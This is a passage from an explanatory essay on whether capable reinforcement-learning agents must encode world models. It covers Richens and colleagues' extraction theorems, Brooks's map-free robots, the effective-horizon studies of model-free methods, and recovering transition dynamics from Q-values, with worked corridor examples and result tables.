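The goals were simpler than those in the proof. The agent's first move committed it to producing either an unbroken run of successes or an unbroken run of failures, and the outsider varied the length of one run to find where the agent's choice switched. If p is 0.3, for example, an optimal agent would attempt two successes in a row rather than ten failures, but ten failures rather than three successes, since 0.3³ is 0.027 and 0.7¹⁰ is 0.028. Taking the run of successes as 2.5 long, halfway between two and three, and solving for the value of p that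 makes the two runs equally likely gives an estimate of about 0.28.

The average error of the recovered probabilities fell with more training and with deeper goals:

| Maximum goal depth | 500 training moves | 2,000 training moves | 10,000 training moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 20 | 0.160 | 0.088 | 0.044 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
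| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

When the agent has 10,000 moves of experience, deeper goals halve the error between depth 10 and depth 50, but the error stays at 0.031 from depth 200 to depth 600. With 500 moves, the error barely changes with depth. This is probably because an outsider cannot recover a better model than the agent has. There are 100 combinations of state and action, so the agent observes each one an average of five times in 500 moves and 100 times in 10,000. Deeper goals let the outsider read the agent's estimates more precisely, but they can't correct errors in those estimates.

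None of the agents satisfied the assumptions of Theorem 1. At every level of training and every depth, Richens and colleagues found some goals with a regret of 1, meaning complete failure, and the theorem guarantees nothing when δ = 1. The recovered models were still fairly accurate, and their average error shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem gives for the worst case. Richens and colleagues conclude that low average regret on long goals is enough in practice. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) has since given a proof along these lines, using an average instead of the worst case.

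An agent can have regret close to 1 and still reveal an accurate model. Suppose that a transition has probability 0.5, the agent's estimate is 0.51, and the goal is either a hundred successes in a row or 95 failures in a row. By the agent's estimate the hundred successes are slightly more likely, so it chooses them. They are actually 32 times less likely, and the regret is 0.97. With longer runs the regret gets as close to 1 as one likes. But an outsider who finds the agent's switching point will still recover a probability close to 0.51. On very deep goals, tiny errors in the agent's estimates can cause large regret, even though the outcomes are almost impossible anyway. This makes the agents' failures less damning than they look, but it also makes the regret bound a poor measure of competence on such goals.

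A bigger limitation is that the tested agents were model-based. Each one learned a transition function from its experience and used it to work out the best policy for any goal it received. The extraction method used only the agent's choices, not the learned function, so the experiment is a fair test of the method. But it provides no evidence about whether model-free training produces a world model, because every agent was designed to learn one.

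Lu and colleagues ran a similar test, also with 20 states, 5 actions and agents that planned on a learned model. For the transitions that passed their filter, the measured error stayed close to their bound. At n = 100, their bound was 0.67%, while the bound from Theorem 1 was much looser, at about 5.3%. Letcher and colleagues have since examined agents trained without a model, and report that the agents' Q-values encode accurate dynamics.

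### "No model-free path"

On their conference poster, Richens and colleagues conclude from Theorem 1 that there is "No model-free path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and they advise researchers to concentrate on learning good world models. The lay summary of *General agents need world models* states the lesson as "no capability without understanding".

The conclusion depends on the premises described above: a finite, fully observable environment in which the agent can always get back to where it was, a deterministic policy, and a regret bound over goals with many steps. It also depends on the strict definition of a world model and on the assumption that an agent has learned whatever an outsider can compute from its policy. The lay summary goes further than the proof. Richens and colleagues say they have shown only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for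 planning or anything else, and they make no claim about what the agent knows.

Theorem 1 places no restriction on how the agent was trained, so the slogan should not be read as ruling out a model-free route to a general agent. The theorem applies to model-free learners that satisfy the regret bound as well as to planners. Richens and colleagues count this as an advantage, because it would let engineers extract a model from a capable model-free agent and use it to check the agent's plans. The theorem does exclude a general agent whose policy leaves the environment's dynamics undetermined.

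Richens and colleagues argue that if learning a model is unavoidable, one reason for preferring model-free methods disappears, and engineers might as well learn the model directly and plan with it. But if model-free training produces the model anyway, one could equally conclude that there is no need to build one separately. Which approach is better depends on cost, data and reliability, which the theorem doesn't address.

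Their claim about the limits of AI is more robust. If an environment is too complicated or unpredictable for anyone to learn an accurate model of it, no agent can satisfy the regret bound there on long goals, however it was trained. Training a general agent is therefore at least as hard as learning the model. This would matter in practice wherever the dynamics are hard to learn, but it limits only agents that must perform well on every goal up to a given depth.

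The theorem also applies to lookup tables. Suppose a table had one entry for each goal in the slippery corridor, and the entries for the ten-try goals were left, left, left, and then right from k = 3 onwards. An outsider could read the probability 0.3, give or take 0.055, from the point where "left" changes to "right", without running the agent. By the standard of Richens and colleagues, such a table encodes part of a world model. Theorem 1 does not apply to the original list, "right, right", because the list doesn't take goals as an input. It also does not apply to an agent that handles only one-step goals, which the paper's second theorem covers.

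## The view that narrow or short-sighted skill needs no model

Theorem 1 does not cover agents that have a single fixed goal or never look past their next move, but a lot of useful behaviour comes from such agents. Some researchers have argued that this kind of competence needs no model. The best-known version of the argument came from a roboticist.

### Robots without maps

Mobile robots of the 1980s typically turned their sensor readings into a map, planned a route on the map and then moved. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) described a series of robots that skipped the first two stages and still ran without supervision in ordinary offices. He divided their software into activities that all ran at once, each linking the sensors directly to the motors, instead of modules that passed descriptions of the world to one another.

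His first robot had three layers of activity, none of which predicted where a move would lead. The lowest kept the robot from hitting things by treating each sonar echo as a push away from the object that caused it, adding up the pushes and moving in the resulting direction. The second made the robot wander by choosing a new heading every ten seconds or so. The third looked for distant places and headed towards them, while the lowest layer went on steering around obstacles.

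Brooks inferred that engineers could build intelligence gradually, one complete activity at a time, without a central store of knowledge about the world. He also held that representations exist only in the eye or mind of the observer. *Brooks*, a set of University at Buffalo course notes on the paper, likens this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we attribute beliefs to a system because doing so helps us describe and predict it. Virgo and colleagues' doorstop fits Brooks's view, since its "belief" belongs mostly to the person describing it.

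The same notes contain the objection that memory, reasoning and learning by being told things all seem to require concepts, and therefore representations. David Kirsh's doubts are plain from the title of his article, "Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?", which the journal printed straight after Brooks's.

Brooks's robots are good evidence that a machine can move safely through a cluttered, changing place without a model of it. They are weaker evidence about intelligence in general, because each robot had a fixed set of behaviors. Getting the wandering robot to fetch a mug from the second office, or to visit the offices in reverse order, would have required building another layer. The ability to be told things, which the course notes treat as essential, is roughly what a goal-conditioned agent has and these robots lacked.

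### Goals and steps

Claims about competence without a model are easier to sort out if we ask whether the agent has one goal or many, and whether success depends on one step or many. The table shows what an outsider can infer about the transition function from the choices of an agent that is optimal for its goals.

| | Success depends on one step | Success depends on many steps |
|---|---|---|
| One goal | In each state, no other action is more likely to reach the target | In each state, no other action is better in the long run |
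| Many goals | The best action for every set of target states, but no bound on any single probability (Theorem 2) | Close estimates if the goals are long sequences (Theorem 1), but possibly nothing if they are only destinations |

In the top left case, which is the simplest, an agent at A only ever has to be at B after its next move. If it goes right, then going right is at least as likely as going left to reach B. An outsider can't tell from this choice how likely either move is to reach B, or what happens at B.

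The policy of an agent with one goal and many steps reveals little more about its environment, even though the agent seems to need more knowledge to act correctly at every step. Suppose the corridor has its usual reward of 1 for entering G, but the floor is slippery, so going right works with some fixed probability and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Going left still always works.

| Chance that "right" works | Value of right at A | Value of right at B | Value of left, at A or B |
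|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0.810 |
| 0.8 | 0.857 | 0.976 | 0.771 |
| 0.3 | 0.592 | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.092 | 0.007 |

The values fall as the floor gets more slippery, but "right" is best in every row. Going left from A wastes a move, and going left from B also takes the agent further from the goal, so neither can help however slippery the floor is. The chances that "right" works at A and at B don't have to be equal. It could work nine times in ten at A and once in a thousand at B, or the other way round. Even if it never worked, "right" would be no worse than "left", since both would be worth nothing. So the policy "always right" is consistent with any value from 0 to 1 for either probability.

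The policy does rule out some corridors. If the effects of the two actions were swapped, "always right" would keep the agent at the wall forever. A single-goal policy therefore gives an outsider one ranking for each state, which is little information about the environment's dynamics. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the size Richens and colleagues used in their experiment, the policy is a list of 20 choices, while the transition function has up to 1,900 independent probabilities.

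### How far ahead a game-playing agent has to look

The corridor is so easy that this result might seem specific to it. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) examined the question on a much larger scale in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. They wanted to know why model-free methods with neural networks master some games and fail completely at others. They collected 155 deterministic environments from standard benchmarks (67 based on Atari games, 55 on levels of the Procgen games and 33 on small grid worlds), with episodes of between 10 and 200 moves. For each environment, a program enumerated every state, up to tens of millions, and recorded where every action led. This gave the researchers a perfect model of every environment, which let them check how well an agent could do without one.

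They started from the Q-function of a policy that chooses every action at random. Each entry is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes one particular action and then behaves randomly until the episode ends. An agent that acts greedily on these values takes the action with the highest one. This seems a poor way to choose, since the agent will not in fact behave randomly afterwards. But in the original corridor it works:

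| Action | Value if random moves follow | Value if the best moves follow |
|---|---|---|
| Right at A | 0.712 | 0.9 |
| Left at A | 0.583 | 0.81 |
| Right at B | 1 | 1 |
| Left at B | 0.583 | 0.81 |

The numbers in the middle column are too low, but they rank the actions correctly. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the same was true in 104 of the 155 environments, where every policy that was greedy on the random policy's values was optimal. They also trained agents with PPO, a widely used model-free method, for five million moves in each environment:

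| | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy action on random-play values is optimal | 80 | 24 |
| It is not optimal | 15 | 36 |

PPO solved 77% of the environments with the property and 29% of those without it. Laidlaw and colleagues remarked that, at least in these environments, modern algorithms seem to do little more than choose the actions with the highest value under random play.

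The ranking can fail even in a simple case. Suppose that going left from A ends the episode with a reward of 0.3, and going right leads to a room with four levers, one of which gives a reward of 1 and the rest nothing. Random play picks the right lever one time in four, so going right is worth 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 and the greedy agent goes left. One step of value iteration fixes this by replacing each action's value with its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Going right is then worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the agent goes right. Most of the environments that failed the simple test needed only a few such steps.

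The effective horizon puts a number on this. Suppose an algorithm tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with random moves to the end of the episode, and repeats this m times to average out the luck. With A actions available, the effective horizon is

H = k + log_A m

and the number of moves the algorithm needs grows as A to the power H, where the worst case grows as A to the power of the whole episode's length. For the first 50 moves of the Atari game *Freeway*, H is at most 10.2. PPO and DQN, another model-free method, each solved it in under 1.5 million moves, while the worst-case formula gives about 10^25.

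An agent can care about distant rewards even when the effective horizon is short. Laidlaw and colleagues describe one environment where every good action earns a point and another where the same points arrive only at the end of the episode. The effective horizon is equally short in both, because the values of random play include rewards however late they come. But if exactly one sequence of 50 moves earns anything, the effective horizon is about 50. The random-play values still favour the right first move, but so slightly that no realistic number of attempts would show it.

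A model-based agent would simulate sequences of actions, but the algorithm behind the definition plans without a model by trying them out in the environment itself. This is close to what Brooks meant when he said that the world is its own best model. For this to work, the agent has to be able to fail safely and start again. In a deterministic game that always begins in the same position, it can even end up with a fixed list of moves that it plays without using the screen.

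Such a list stops working once the environment is random. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, made the 155 environments random by adding a 25% chance at each move that the previous action would be repeated. Acting greedily on random-play values still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return in more than half of them, and in many others it did so after at most four steps of value iteration. They also wrote a model-free algorithm, SQIRL, that estimates the random-play values with a neural network and applies a few steps of value iteration to the recorded moves. It found an optimal policy in 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and in none of those where both failed.

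*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) proposes, as a possible explanation, that deep reinforcement learning approximates a simple kind of inference, in which the agent takes the action most likely to have come first, given that the episode ends in success. If episodes can only succeed or fail, this is the same as acting greedily on random-play values, since an action's value is then the chance that random play succeeds after it.

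This work supports the view that an agent can pursue one goal over many steps without a model. It can play well for dozens of moves if it has a roughly correct value for each action, without predicting the next screen. But Laidlaw and colleagues measured how hard it is to find a good policy, not what a trained network contains. Their environments were also games with a fixed reward, some cut short to keep the number of states manageable, so the results provide little evidence about agents that must take on new tasks.

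### Many goals, one step ahead

Richens and colleagues prove a theorem about the case in the bottom left of the table. Their Theorem 1 gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1, and they wanted to know whether this was a weakness of the proof or a fact about such agents. They define a myopic goal as a set of target states, one of which the agent must reach with its next move. An optimal myopic agent is optimal for every such set. Combining goals adds nothing new, because "be at A or be at B after the next move" is the goal with the set {A, B}.

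For a starting state s and a set of targets Y, the agent should choose the action a that maximises

Σ P(s′ | s, a), summed over the states s′ in Y.

An optimal myopic agent needs only these best actions, so it can store them in a table with one entry for each starting state and each set. The corridor has three positions and therefore eight sets, which makes 24 entries. When the agent starts at A, the entries include "for {B}, right", "for {A}, left" and "for {B, G}, right". The entries for the empty set and the set of all three positions don't matter, since the agent always fails at the first and always succeeds at the second.

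Suppose an outsider has the whole table and wants to know the chance of reaching B by going right from A. By Theorem 2, the outsider can't bound this probability at all. If the choice of action makes no difference in the environment, so that "left" and "right" from A both lead to B with probability 0.37, then both actions are equally good for every target set, and every choice in the table is optimal. The same is true if the probability is 0.99 or 0.02. Every table is therefore consistent with every value of the probability, and the best error bound anyone could state is the trivial bound of 1.

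(One small restriction applies. Richens and colleagues require that the agent can get from any state to any other, so the chance of staying put in a state can't be exactly 1 for every action. It can be as close to 1 as one likes.)

The motionless corridor example used a similar trick, but it needed invented rewards. One-step goals leave no room for invented rewards, yet the agent's choices still fit the model because all the choices are equally good.

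The size of the table makes no difference. With 20 states, an optimal myopic agent's table has 20 × 2^20 entries, or about 21 million, and an outsider who read them all could not bound any transition probability. The eleven entries for the slippery corridor's ten-try goals are enough to estimate one transition probability to within about 0.05. Richens and colleagues conclude that world models become necessary only for agents that pursue goals with several sub-goals over several steps.

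### What one-step choices still show

Theorem 2 is about each probability taken alone, so it does not rule out other kinds of information. The calculations here are not in Richens and colleagues' paper.

Suppose that going right from A reaches B with probability x = 0.9, and going left reaches it with probability y = 0.1. When the goal is B, the agent goes right. The possible pairs (x, y) form a square with sides of length 1. From the agent's choice, the outsider can infer that x is at least as large as y, which rules out half of the square, but x could still be anything from 0 to 1, and so could y.

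The agent's choice rules out more possibilities when there are more actions. If five actions can reach the target and the outsider starts with no idea which is best, seeing the agent's choice leaves a fifth of the possibilities. More target sets also help. In the corridor, with two actions and three positions, an outsider can learn for each position whether going right is more likely to reach it than going left. Each action's probabilities add up to 1, so right can't be more likely to reach all three positions or less likely to reach all three. That leaves six possible patterns, and the table picks out one of them.

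Theorem 2 survives almost intact if ties between actions are forbidden, which answers the objection that its proof depends on a freakish environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* assumes only that at least one action somewhere makes a difference, and most people would assume a good deal more about any real environment. In the dry corridor, going right from A always reaches B and going left never does. Suppose instead that the agent's action counts only one time in a hundred, and that otherwise an outside force moves it to B with probability 0.37. Going right then reaches B with probability 0.3763 and going left with probability 0.3663. Right is still strictly better for B, and the best action for every other set is unchanged. A different outside force can bring the probability of reaching B as close as one likes to any value between 0 and 1.

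So an optimal myopic agent must know, in effect, how its actions rank for every target, but not how much the choice between them matters. A surgeon would be in the same position if they always picked the treatment with the better survival rate but could not say whether the rates were 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%. Under Richens and colleagues' definition, such a ranking isn't a world model, because it bounds no probability. Whether it counts as some weaker kind of model depends on how much importance one gives to a ranking.

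### Bets at known odds

The ranking is much more informative if the outsider knows the success probability of one of the actions being ranked. Suppose a button at A carries the agent to B with a probability that the outsider sets and the agent can read. The agent's only goal is to be at B after its next move. If going right works with probability 0.3, an optimal agent presses the button when it is set to 0.35 or more and goes right when it is set to 0.25 or less. By trying ten evenly spaced settings from 0.05 to 0.95, the outsider learns that the probability is between 0.25 and 0.35. This is about as precise as the ten-try goals of depth 21, but uses a single one-step goal.

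This is an old idea. In the 1920s the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring the strength of a person's belief by the odds at which they would bet on it. Savage's theorem, which Richens and colleagues discuss, also concerns a single decision, and it yields a unique set of probabilities. It can do so because Savage's agent must rank every conceivable act, including bets on events divided as finely as one likes. A policy names only the best of the actions that happen to be available. (As before, these are the agent's own probabilities, which need not be accurate.)

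Theorem 2 therefore depends on the agent's limited range of comparisons as well as on its short horizon. A myopic agent can compare only the environment's own one-step transitions, all of which are unknown to the outsider. Long goals use the environment itself to provide a known probability for comparison, as a button would. In the ten-try goals, each value of k makes the agent compare a transition probability with a fixed number (about 0.26 for k = 2), which the outsider can calculate without knowing anything about the floor.

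One try is enough to get a single such number. The goals in *What Capable Agents Must Know* have the same form as those of Theorem 1, with n attempts at a transition, and the paper calls the case n = 1 "purely myopic". In the slippery corridor, the agent would first choose a marker action that commits it to success or to failure, then go to A and go right once. An optimal agent bets on success if the probability of success is above one half and on failure if it is below. An outsider who guesses 0.75 in the first case and 0.25 in the second is never wrong by more than 0.25. That is a poor model, but its error is bounded, whereas Theorem 2 rules out any bound for the agents it calls myopic. The two papers use "myopic" differently, and a goal with one attempt has depth 3 by Richens and colleagues' count.

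*What Capable Agents Must Know* adds that accurate modelling isn't required when n = 1, which is true, and that trivial or constant policies can suffice for immediate control. But constant policies don't suffice for every one of the paper's one-attempt goals. On a dry floor, an agent that always bets on failure is certain to lose a bet about the transition from A to B. It would still do well on average. In a deterministic environment with 1,000 states, each action leads to only one state, so an agent that bet against every transition would be right 99.9% of the time.

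### Many destinations

Whether Theorem 1 covers an agent that handles many goals over many steps depends on the goals, because depth counts sub-goals. A trip to a single destination has depth 1 whether it takes two moves or two thousand. The following argument, like the one about rankings, is an addition to Richens and colleagues' results.

Even if an agent can reach any state from anywhere, with no deadline, an outsider who knows its whole policy, including its choices for every one-step goal, can't bound a single transition probability. The policy would again be optimal in an environment where actions make no difference, provided the agent drifts at random and can get from any state to any other. It would eventually visit every state whatever it did, so it would reach every destination with probability 1, just as it does in the real environment. It would also remain optimal for the one-step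 goals, because all choices would be equally good.

Because this agent has unlimited time, it can make up for any slip by trying again, so it could find its way to any room in a building without accounting for how often slips happen. A person watching it would probably still say that it knew the building. If speed mattered, the agent would have reason to compare routes, and its choices would show which was quicker.

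The goals in Theorem 1 avoid this because they contain steps the agent can try only once. A robot that can fall on the stairs and get up again any number of times can always take the stairs. If one fall ends the task, it has to weigh the stairs against the lift. Its choice shows which is riskier, but it takes many such choices, with different numbers of trips, to show by how much.

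## What a Q-function says about the environment that a policy does not

On the strict view neither a Q-table nor a stored policy is a model, and on the inclusive view both are minimal ones. But a policy records only which action is best, while a Q-function records how good each action is. In the slippery corridor, "right" was always the best action, but its value fell as the floor got more slippery. Someone who knew the reward, the discount factor and that the floor was equally slippery everywhere could work out from the value 0.592 in the agent's Q-table that "right" works three times in ten.

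Letcher and colleagues turn this idea into a general method. They take an agent's Q-values, policy and the reward it trained on, and solve Bellman's equation for the transition function instead of the values.

### Matching each value to a next state

Start with the original corridor, where every move has one certain outcome. By Bellman's equation, each Q-value is then a sum that depends only on the next state, and an outsider can work out this sum for each position in advance:

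| Position | Reward on arrival | Value of being there | Reward + 0.9 × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| G | 1 | 0 (the episode is over) | 1 |

We can call the last column the arrival score. Every Q-value must equal the arrival score of the state its action leads to. Going right from A has a value of 0.9, so it leads to B. Going right from B has a value of 1, so it leads to G. Both "left" moves have a value of 0.81, so both lead to A. The outsider has recovered the whole "Next state" column from an agent with one goal, even though the agent's policy was compatible with almost any transition probabilities. Letcher and colleagues call this column matching because, with several goals, the scores form a matrix with a column for each state.

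Besides the Q-table, the procedure requires the outsider to know the reward, the discount factor, the policy that the values belong to, and that no move is random. It also helps if the policy is good. For the policy "left everywhere", the values of A and B are both 0, so both positions have an arrival score of 0, and the outsider can tell only that going right from B leads to G.

Even the optimal values can fail to identify the next state. Suppose the corridor has another state, C, from which "right" leads to B and "left" stays put. Like A, C is one move from B, so its value is also 0.9 and its arrival score is also 0.81. The value of going left from B is still 0.81, but the outsider can no longer tell whether the move ends at A or C. The same is true of the "left" moves from A and C, so eight maps fit the Q-table. With a single goal and no other reward, any two states at the same distance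 from the goal have the same value, so the outsider can't tell them apart as destinations.

Lowering the reward by 0.01 on every arrival at C breaks the tie. C's arrival score drops to 0.80 while A's stays at 0.81, so each value again matches exactly one state. But the two scores are now so close that a small error in the Q-values could swap them. For a single goal, Letcher and colleagues prove that the map is right if every Q-value is off by less than the smallest gap between scores divided by 2(1 + γ). This limit is about 0.024 in the original corridor and about 0.0026 in the one with C. They also construct environments in which no method is guaranteed to find the right map once the errors reach half the gap.

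An earlier paper, *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (Adamczyk, 2025), uses nearly the same idea. It rearranges Bellman's equation for environments without randomness, so that the value of the next state is (Q − r)/γ, where r is the reward for the move. For going right from A this is 0.9/0.9 = 1, which is the value of B. This identifies the next state as long as no two states have the same value. Letcher and colleagues object that the approximate version of this result needs states that are far apart to have clearly different values, which rarely happens in practice, and that it covers only one goal. The methods also differ in how they handle the penalty at C. A and C still have the same value, 0.9, so the value of the next state doesn't distinguish them, but the arrival score does because it includes the reward.

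### Why the motionless model no longer fits

The motionless corridor could have false transitions and the same Q* values only because its reward was free to change. Here the reward is fixed. If going right from A left the agent at A, that action's value under the true reward would be 0.81, but the table has 0.9. The motionless model made up the difference with an invented reward of 0.09.

So whether a Q-function is closer than a policy to being a model depends partly on whether the reward counts as part of what the agent has.

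Cheikhi and Russo (2024), in *On the Limited Representational Power of Value Functions*, examine the values of states under one policy, without separate values for each action, when the reward is not fixed. The method used for the motionless corridor works here too, so for any such values and any transition function, we can choose a reward that makes them consistent.

One question is how much data a learner needs. Suppose a house has many lamps that switch on and off independently, and every lit lamp gives a reward. The value of a state is then a sum with one term per lamp. A model-based learner that knows the lamps are independent can study each one separately. A model-free learner can use the fact that the value is a sum, but with suitable rewards the value could also be a sum in a house where the lamps influence one another. So a learner that describes the problem only by the form of its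 values loses the information that the lamps are independent.

Cheikhi and Russo compared a standard model-free method, least-squares temporal difference learning, with simple model-based estimates in five kinds of problem. The model-free method did about as well in the two where the values lost no such information, and much worse in the other three. For one linear system whose parts evolve separately, they prove that the ratio of the model-free method's squared error to the model-based method's grows in proportion to the number of parts. With ten parts and their test settings, the formula gives a ratio of about 9.6. They say the examples are deliberately stylised, and that a model-free method designed around a particular structure might still be efficient. Their result also doesn't count against column matching, which has the reward and a value for every action.

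It also matters that a Q-function gives a value for each action. Under the policy "right everywhere", the corridor's state values are 0.9 and 1, and they would be the same if going left from B kept the agent at B. Letcher and colleagues credit Alexander Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) with a proof that optimal state values determine an environment without randomness, up to a renaming of its states and actions. They add that this fails when outcomes are uncertain. The proof must use the optimal values for many different rewards, because the corridor shows that one reward isn't enough.

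### When outcomes are uncertain

Column matching relies on knowing that every move has a single outcome. Without that assumption, the 0.9 for going right from A could be an average. An action that led to G with probability 0.47 and back to A with probability 0.53 would also have a value of 0.9, because 0.47 × 1 + 0.53 × 0.81 is about 0.9. The general equation is

Σ P(s′ | s, a) × M(s′, g) = Q(s, a, g)

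where g is a goal with its own reward, M(s′, g) is the arrival score of s′ for that goal, and the sum runs over next states. An outsider who has the Q-values knows every number in it except the probabilities. For each state and action there is one linear equation per goal, and one unknown per possible next state.

P-learning, the method Letcher and colleagues propose, solves these equations step by step. Q-learning adjusts the values to satisfy Bellman's equation in a fixed environment, whereas P-learning keeps the values fixed and adjusts a guess about the environment. It starts with some probabilities for the next state, computes the value they imply, and compares this with the agent's Q-value. If the implied value is too high, it moves probability away from next states with high scores, and if it is too low, towards them. It then repeats the process. In large or continuous environments,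 a neural network replaces the list of probabilities. The procedure needs no new experience from the environment.

If the equations have only one solution, P-learning finds it. If they have many, Letcher and colleagues prove that it ends at the solution closest to the initial guess, which can be far from the truth. Suppose the outsider starts by assuming that going right from A leads to A, B or G with a probability of one third each. The implied value is 0.903, already close to the required 0.9, so P-learning changes the guess very little. In the variant that keeps the probabilities valid, it stops at about 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. These probabilities satisfy the equation exactly but bear almost no relation to the corridor's actual transitions.

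More goals add more equations. Return to the slippery floor where "right" works with probability 0.8, and train the agent on a second goal as well, with a reward of 1 for entering B, where the episode now also ends. The scores and values for going right from A are:

| Goal | Score of A | Score of B | Score of G | Q-value of right at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach G | 0.771 | 0.878 | 1 | 0.857 |
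| Reach B | 0.878 | 1 | 0 | 0.976 |

From the first row alone, "right" could lead to B with probability 0.8 or straight to G with probability 0.37, in either case otherwise leaving the agent at A. The second row rules out the second possibility, which would give a value of 0.55 instead of 0.976. Since the three probabilities must add up to 1, the two rows together have just one solution, which is 0.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 0 for G.

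For the same two goals, the agent chooses "right" at A both times, and an outsider who saw only these choices could not bound the probability at all. Richens and colleagues needed much deeper goals to estimate such a probability from choices alone. Q-values make this easier because they put every outcome on a scale the outsider already knows, as a button with known odds did for the myopic agent. This requires discounting. If γ were 1, every state from which the agent was sure to reach G eventually would have the same value, and the slippery corridor's values for that goal would all be 1.

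### How many goals are enough

Letcher and colleagues prove how many goals make the transition function unique in a finite environment, given exact Q-values:

| What the outsider knows about the environment | Goals that suffice |
|---|---|
| Every move has one certain outcome | 1 |
| Every move has at most N possible outcomes, and the outsider knows which | N − 1 |
| Every move has at most N possible outcomes, but the outsider does not know which | 2N − 1 |
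| Nothing, beyond the list of states | As many as there are states |

These counts hold for almost every choice of rewards, meaning that rewards drawn at random from a continuous range would have probability 0 of being an exception. But people don't choose rewards at random. They very often use a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, and the corridor with C shows that this choice can be an exception. To avoid this, Letcher and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to the reward before training.

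The paper also covers the usual "reach this state" goals in stochastic environments. With one such goal for every state, any given policy's Q-functions determine the transition function uniquely, except at a finite number of discount factors. In the paper's example with three states and three such goals, the method fails when γ is exactly 1/√2 (about 0.707) and works for any other value.

In general, a single reward is not enough to identify the environment, even if the outsider has its Q-values for many policies and many discount factors. Suppose an action leads to one of three rooms that the agent can never leave, and the rooms pay 0, 1 and 2 on every move. The average payment is 1 if each room is equally likely, and also if the probabilities are a quarter, a half and a quarter. Every Q-value is therefore the same in these two environments, whatever the policy and discount factor. Letcher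 and colleagues show that for any three payments the probabilities can be shifted without changing the average, so for every number of states from four upwards there are environments that no single reward can identify. A second reward, paid only in the middle room, would distinguish the two environments in the example.

Q-values contain errors in practice, and recovering transition probabilities from them magnifies those errors when some goals nearly duplicate one another. The magnification is mild in the most favourable case, where each state has one "reach this state" goal and the policy ignores the goal. In that case, if the errors for an action add up to at most 0.01 across all goals, the recovered probabilities for that action are off by at most about 0.04 in total. For policies that depend on the goal, the error bound includes a factor that can be very large.

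### The Q-values of trained agents

An inaccurate Q-function usually still determines one transition function, though perhaps not the true one. Q-learning in the corridor illustrates this, by a calculation that is not in any of the papers. After its first episode, in which it went right twice, the agent had a value of 1 for going right from B and 0 for everything else. The arrival scores are then 0 for A, 0.9 for B and 1 for G. Column matching gives the correct destination for both "left" moves, which the agent had never tried. But it also gives A as the destination for going right from A, although the agent had just made that move and reached B. The transitions an outsider extracts at this stage therefore reflect the value table rather than the agent's experience.

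Letcher and colleagues tested trained neural networks on Reacher, a simulated robot arm with two joints. The state consists of the two joint angles and the two speeds of rotation. They trained agents with a model-free method, a modern relative of Q-learning, on only four goals, each requiring the fingertip to come close to one of four points. Their theorem for continuous environments like this one requires goals that cover the whole state space, including speeds, and four position goals do not come close to meeting this requirement.

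The learned Q-values were poor, with a normalised error of 0.57 (by the usual convention, always guessing the average gives an error of 1). The transition function that P-learning extracted from them had a normalised error of only 0.00012. The error bounds for finite environments do not explain such a large improvement.

The form of the extracted model is one reason for caution about the second number. The model predicts the current state plus a learned change that starts close to zero. An arm moves only a little from one moment to the next, so such a model has a fairly low error before it has learned anything.

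The planning tests are better evidence, because a model in which nothing moves is useless for planning. Letcher and colleagues computed new policies entirely inside the extracted model and then ran them in the real simulation. The goals were new to the agent: a fingertip position twice as far out as any in training, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular pair of rotation speeds. The policies were close to optimal on all three. The speed result is the most surprising, because no reward in training depended on speed. The agent might still have learned about speed from the position goals. How soon the fingertip will reach a point depends on how fast the arm is already turning, so accurate values for those goals have to vary with speed.

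They got similar results in MountainCar, where a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to climb out. The model extracted from an agent trained on four position goals had a normalised error of 0.0067, and they could use it to plan for new goals, such as reaching the top without exceeding a speed limit. They then trained a second agent only on speed goals. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics.

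Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with very different objectives can encode nearly the same model. That may be right, but the two models also share their mistakes. The network design, training method and extraction procedure were the same for both agents, so some of the resemblance may come from these rather than from what the agents learned about the car.

They also looked at whether better agents have better models. On Reacher, they trained networks of 42 sizes, ten times each, and ranked the sizes by the agents' average return and by the error of the extracted model. The rank correlation was −0.98, so higher return went almost perfectly with lower error. Return also had a correlation of 0.95 with how well policies planned in the extracted model did on unseen goals. But only network size varied. Larger networks may fit the Q-values better, which would improve both the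 agent's choices and the extracted model without either depending on the other.

The cleanest tests of the theory were in FourRooms, a grid of 68 open cells where the agent can move in four directions. Letcher and colleagues used three versions of it:

| Version | What happens on a move | Training goals | Result of planning for unseen goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | The agent goes where it intends | 1, with noise in the reward | Optimal |
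| Windy | Half the time the agent goes 90 degrees to one side or the other | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | Four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

The one-goal result is what the theory predicts. In the windy version, the researchers made extraction easier by restricting it to transitions between neighbouring cells, which leaves 5 unknown probabilities per move instead of 68. In the teleporting version, 20 goals is far fewer than the 68 that the general theorem requires. This is less surprising given that only four cells are random, and each of those has 16 possible destinations. According to the table of theorems, 15 goals would be enough for an outsider who knew the destinations and 31 for one who did not.

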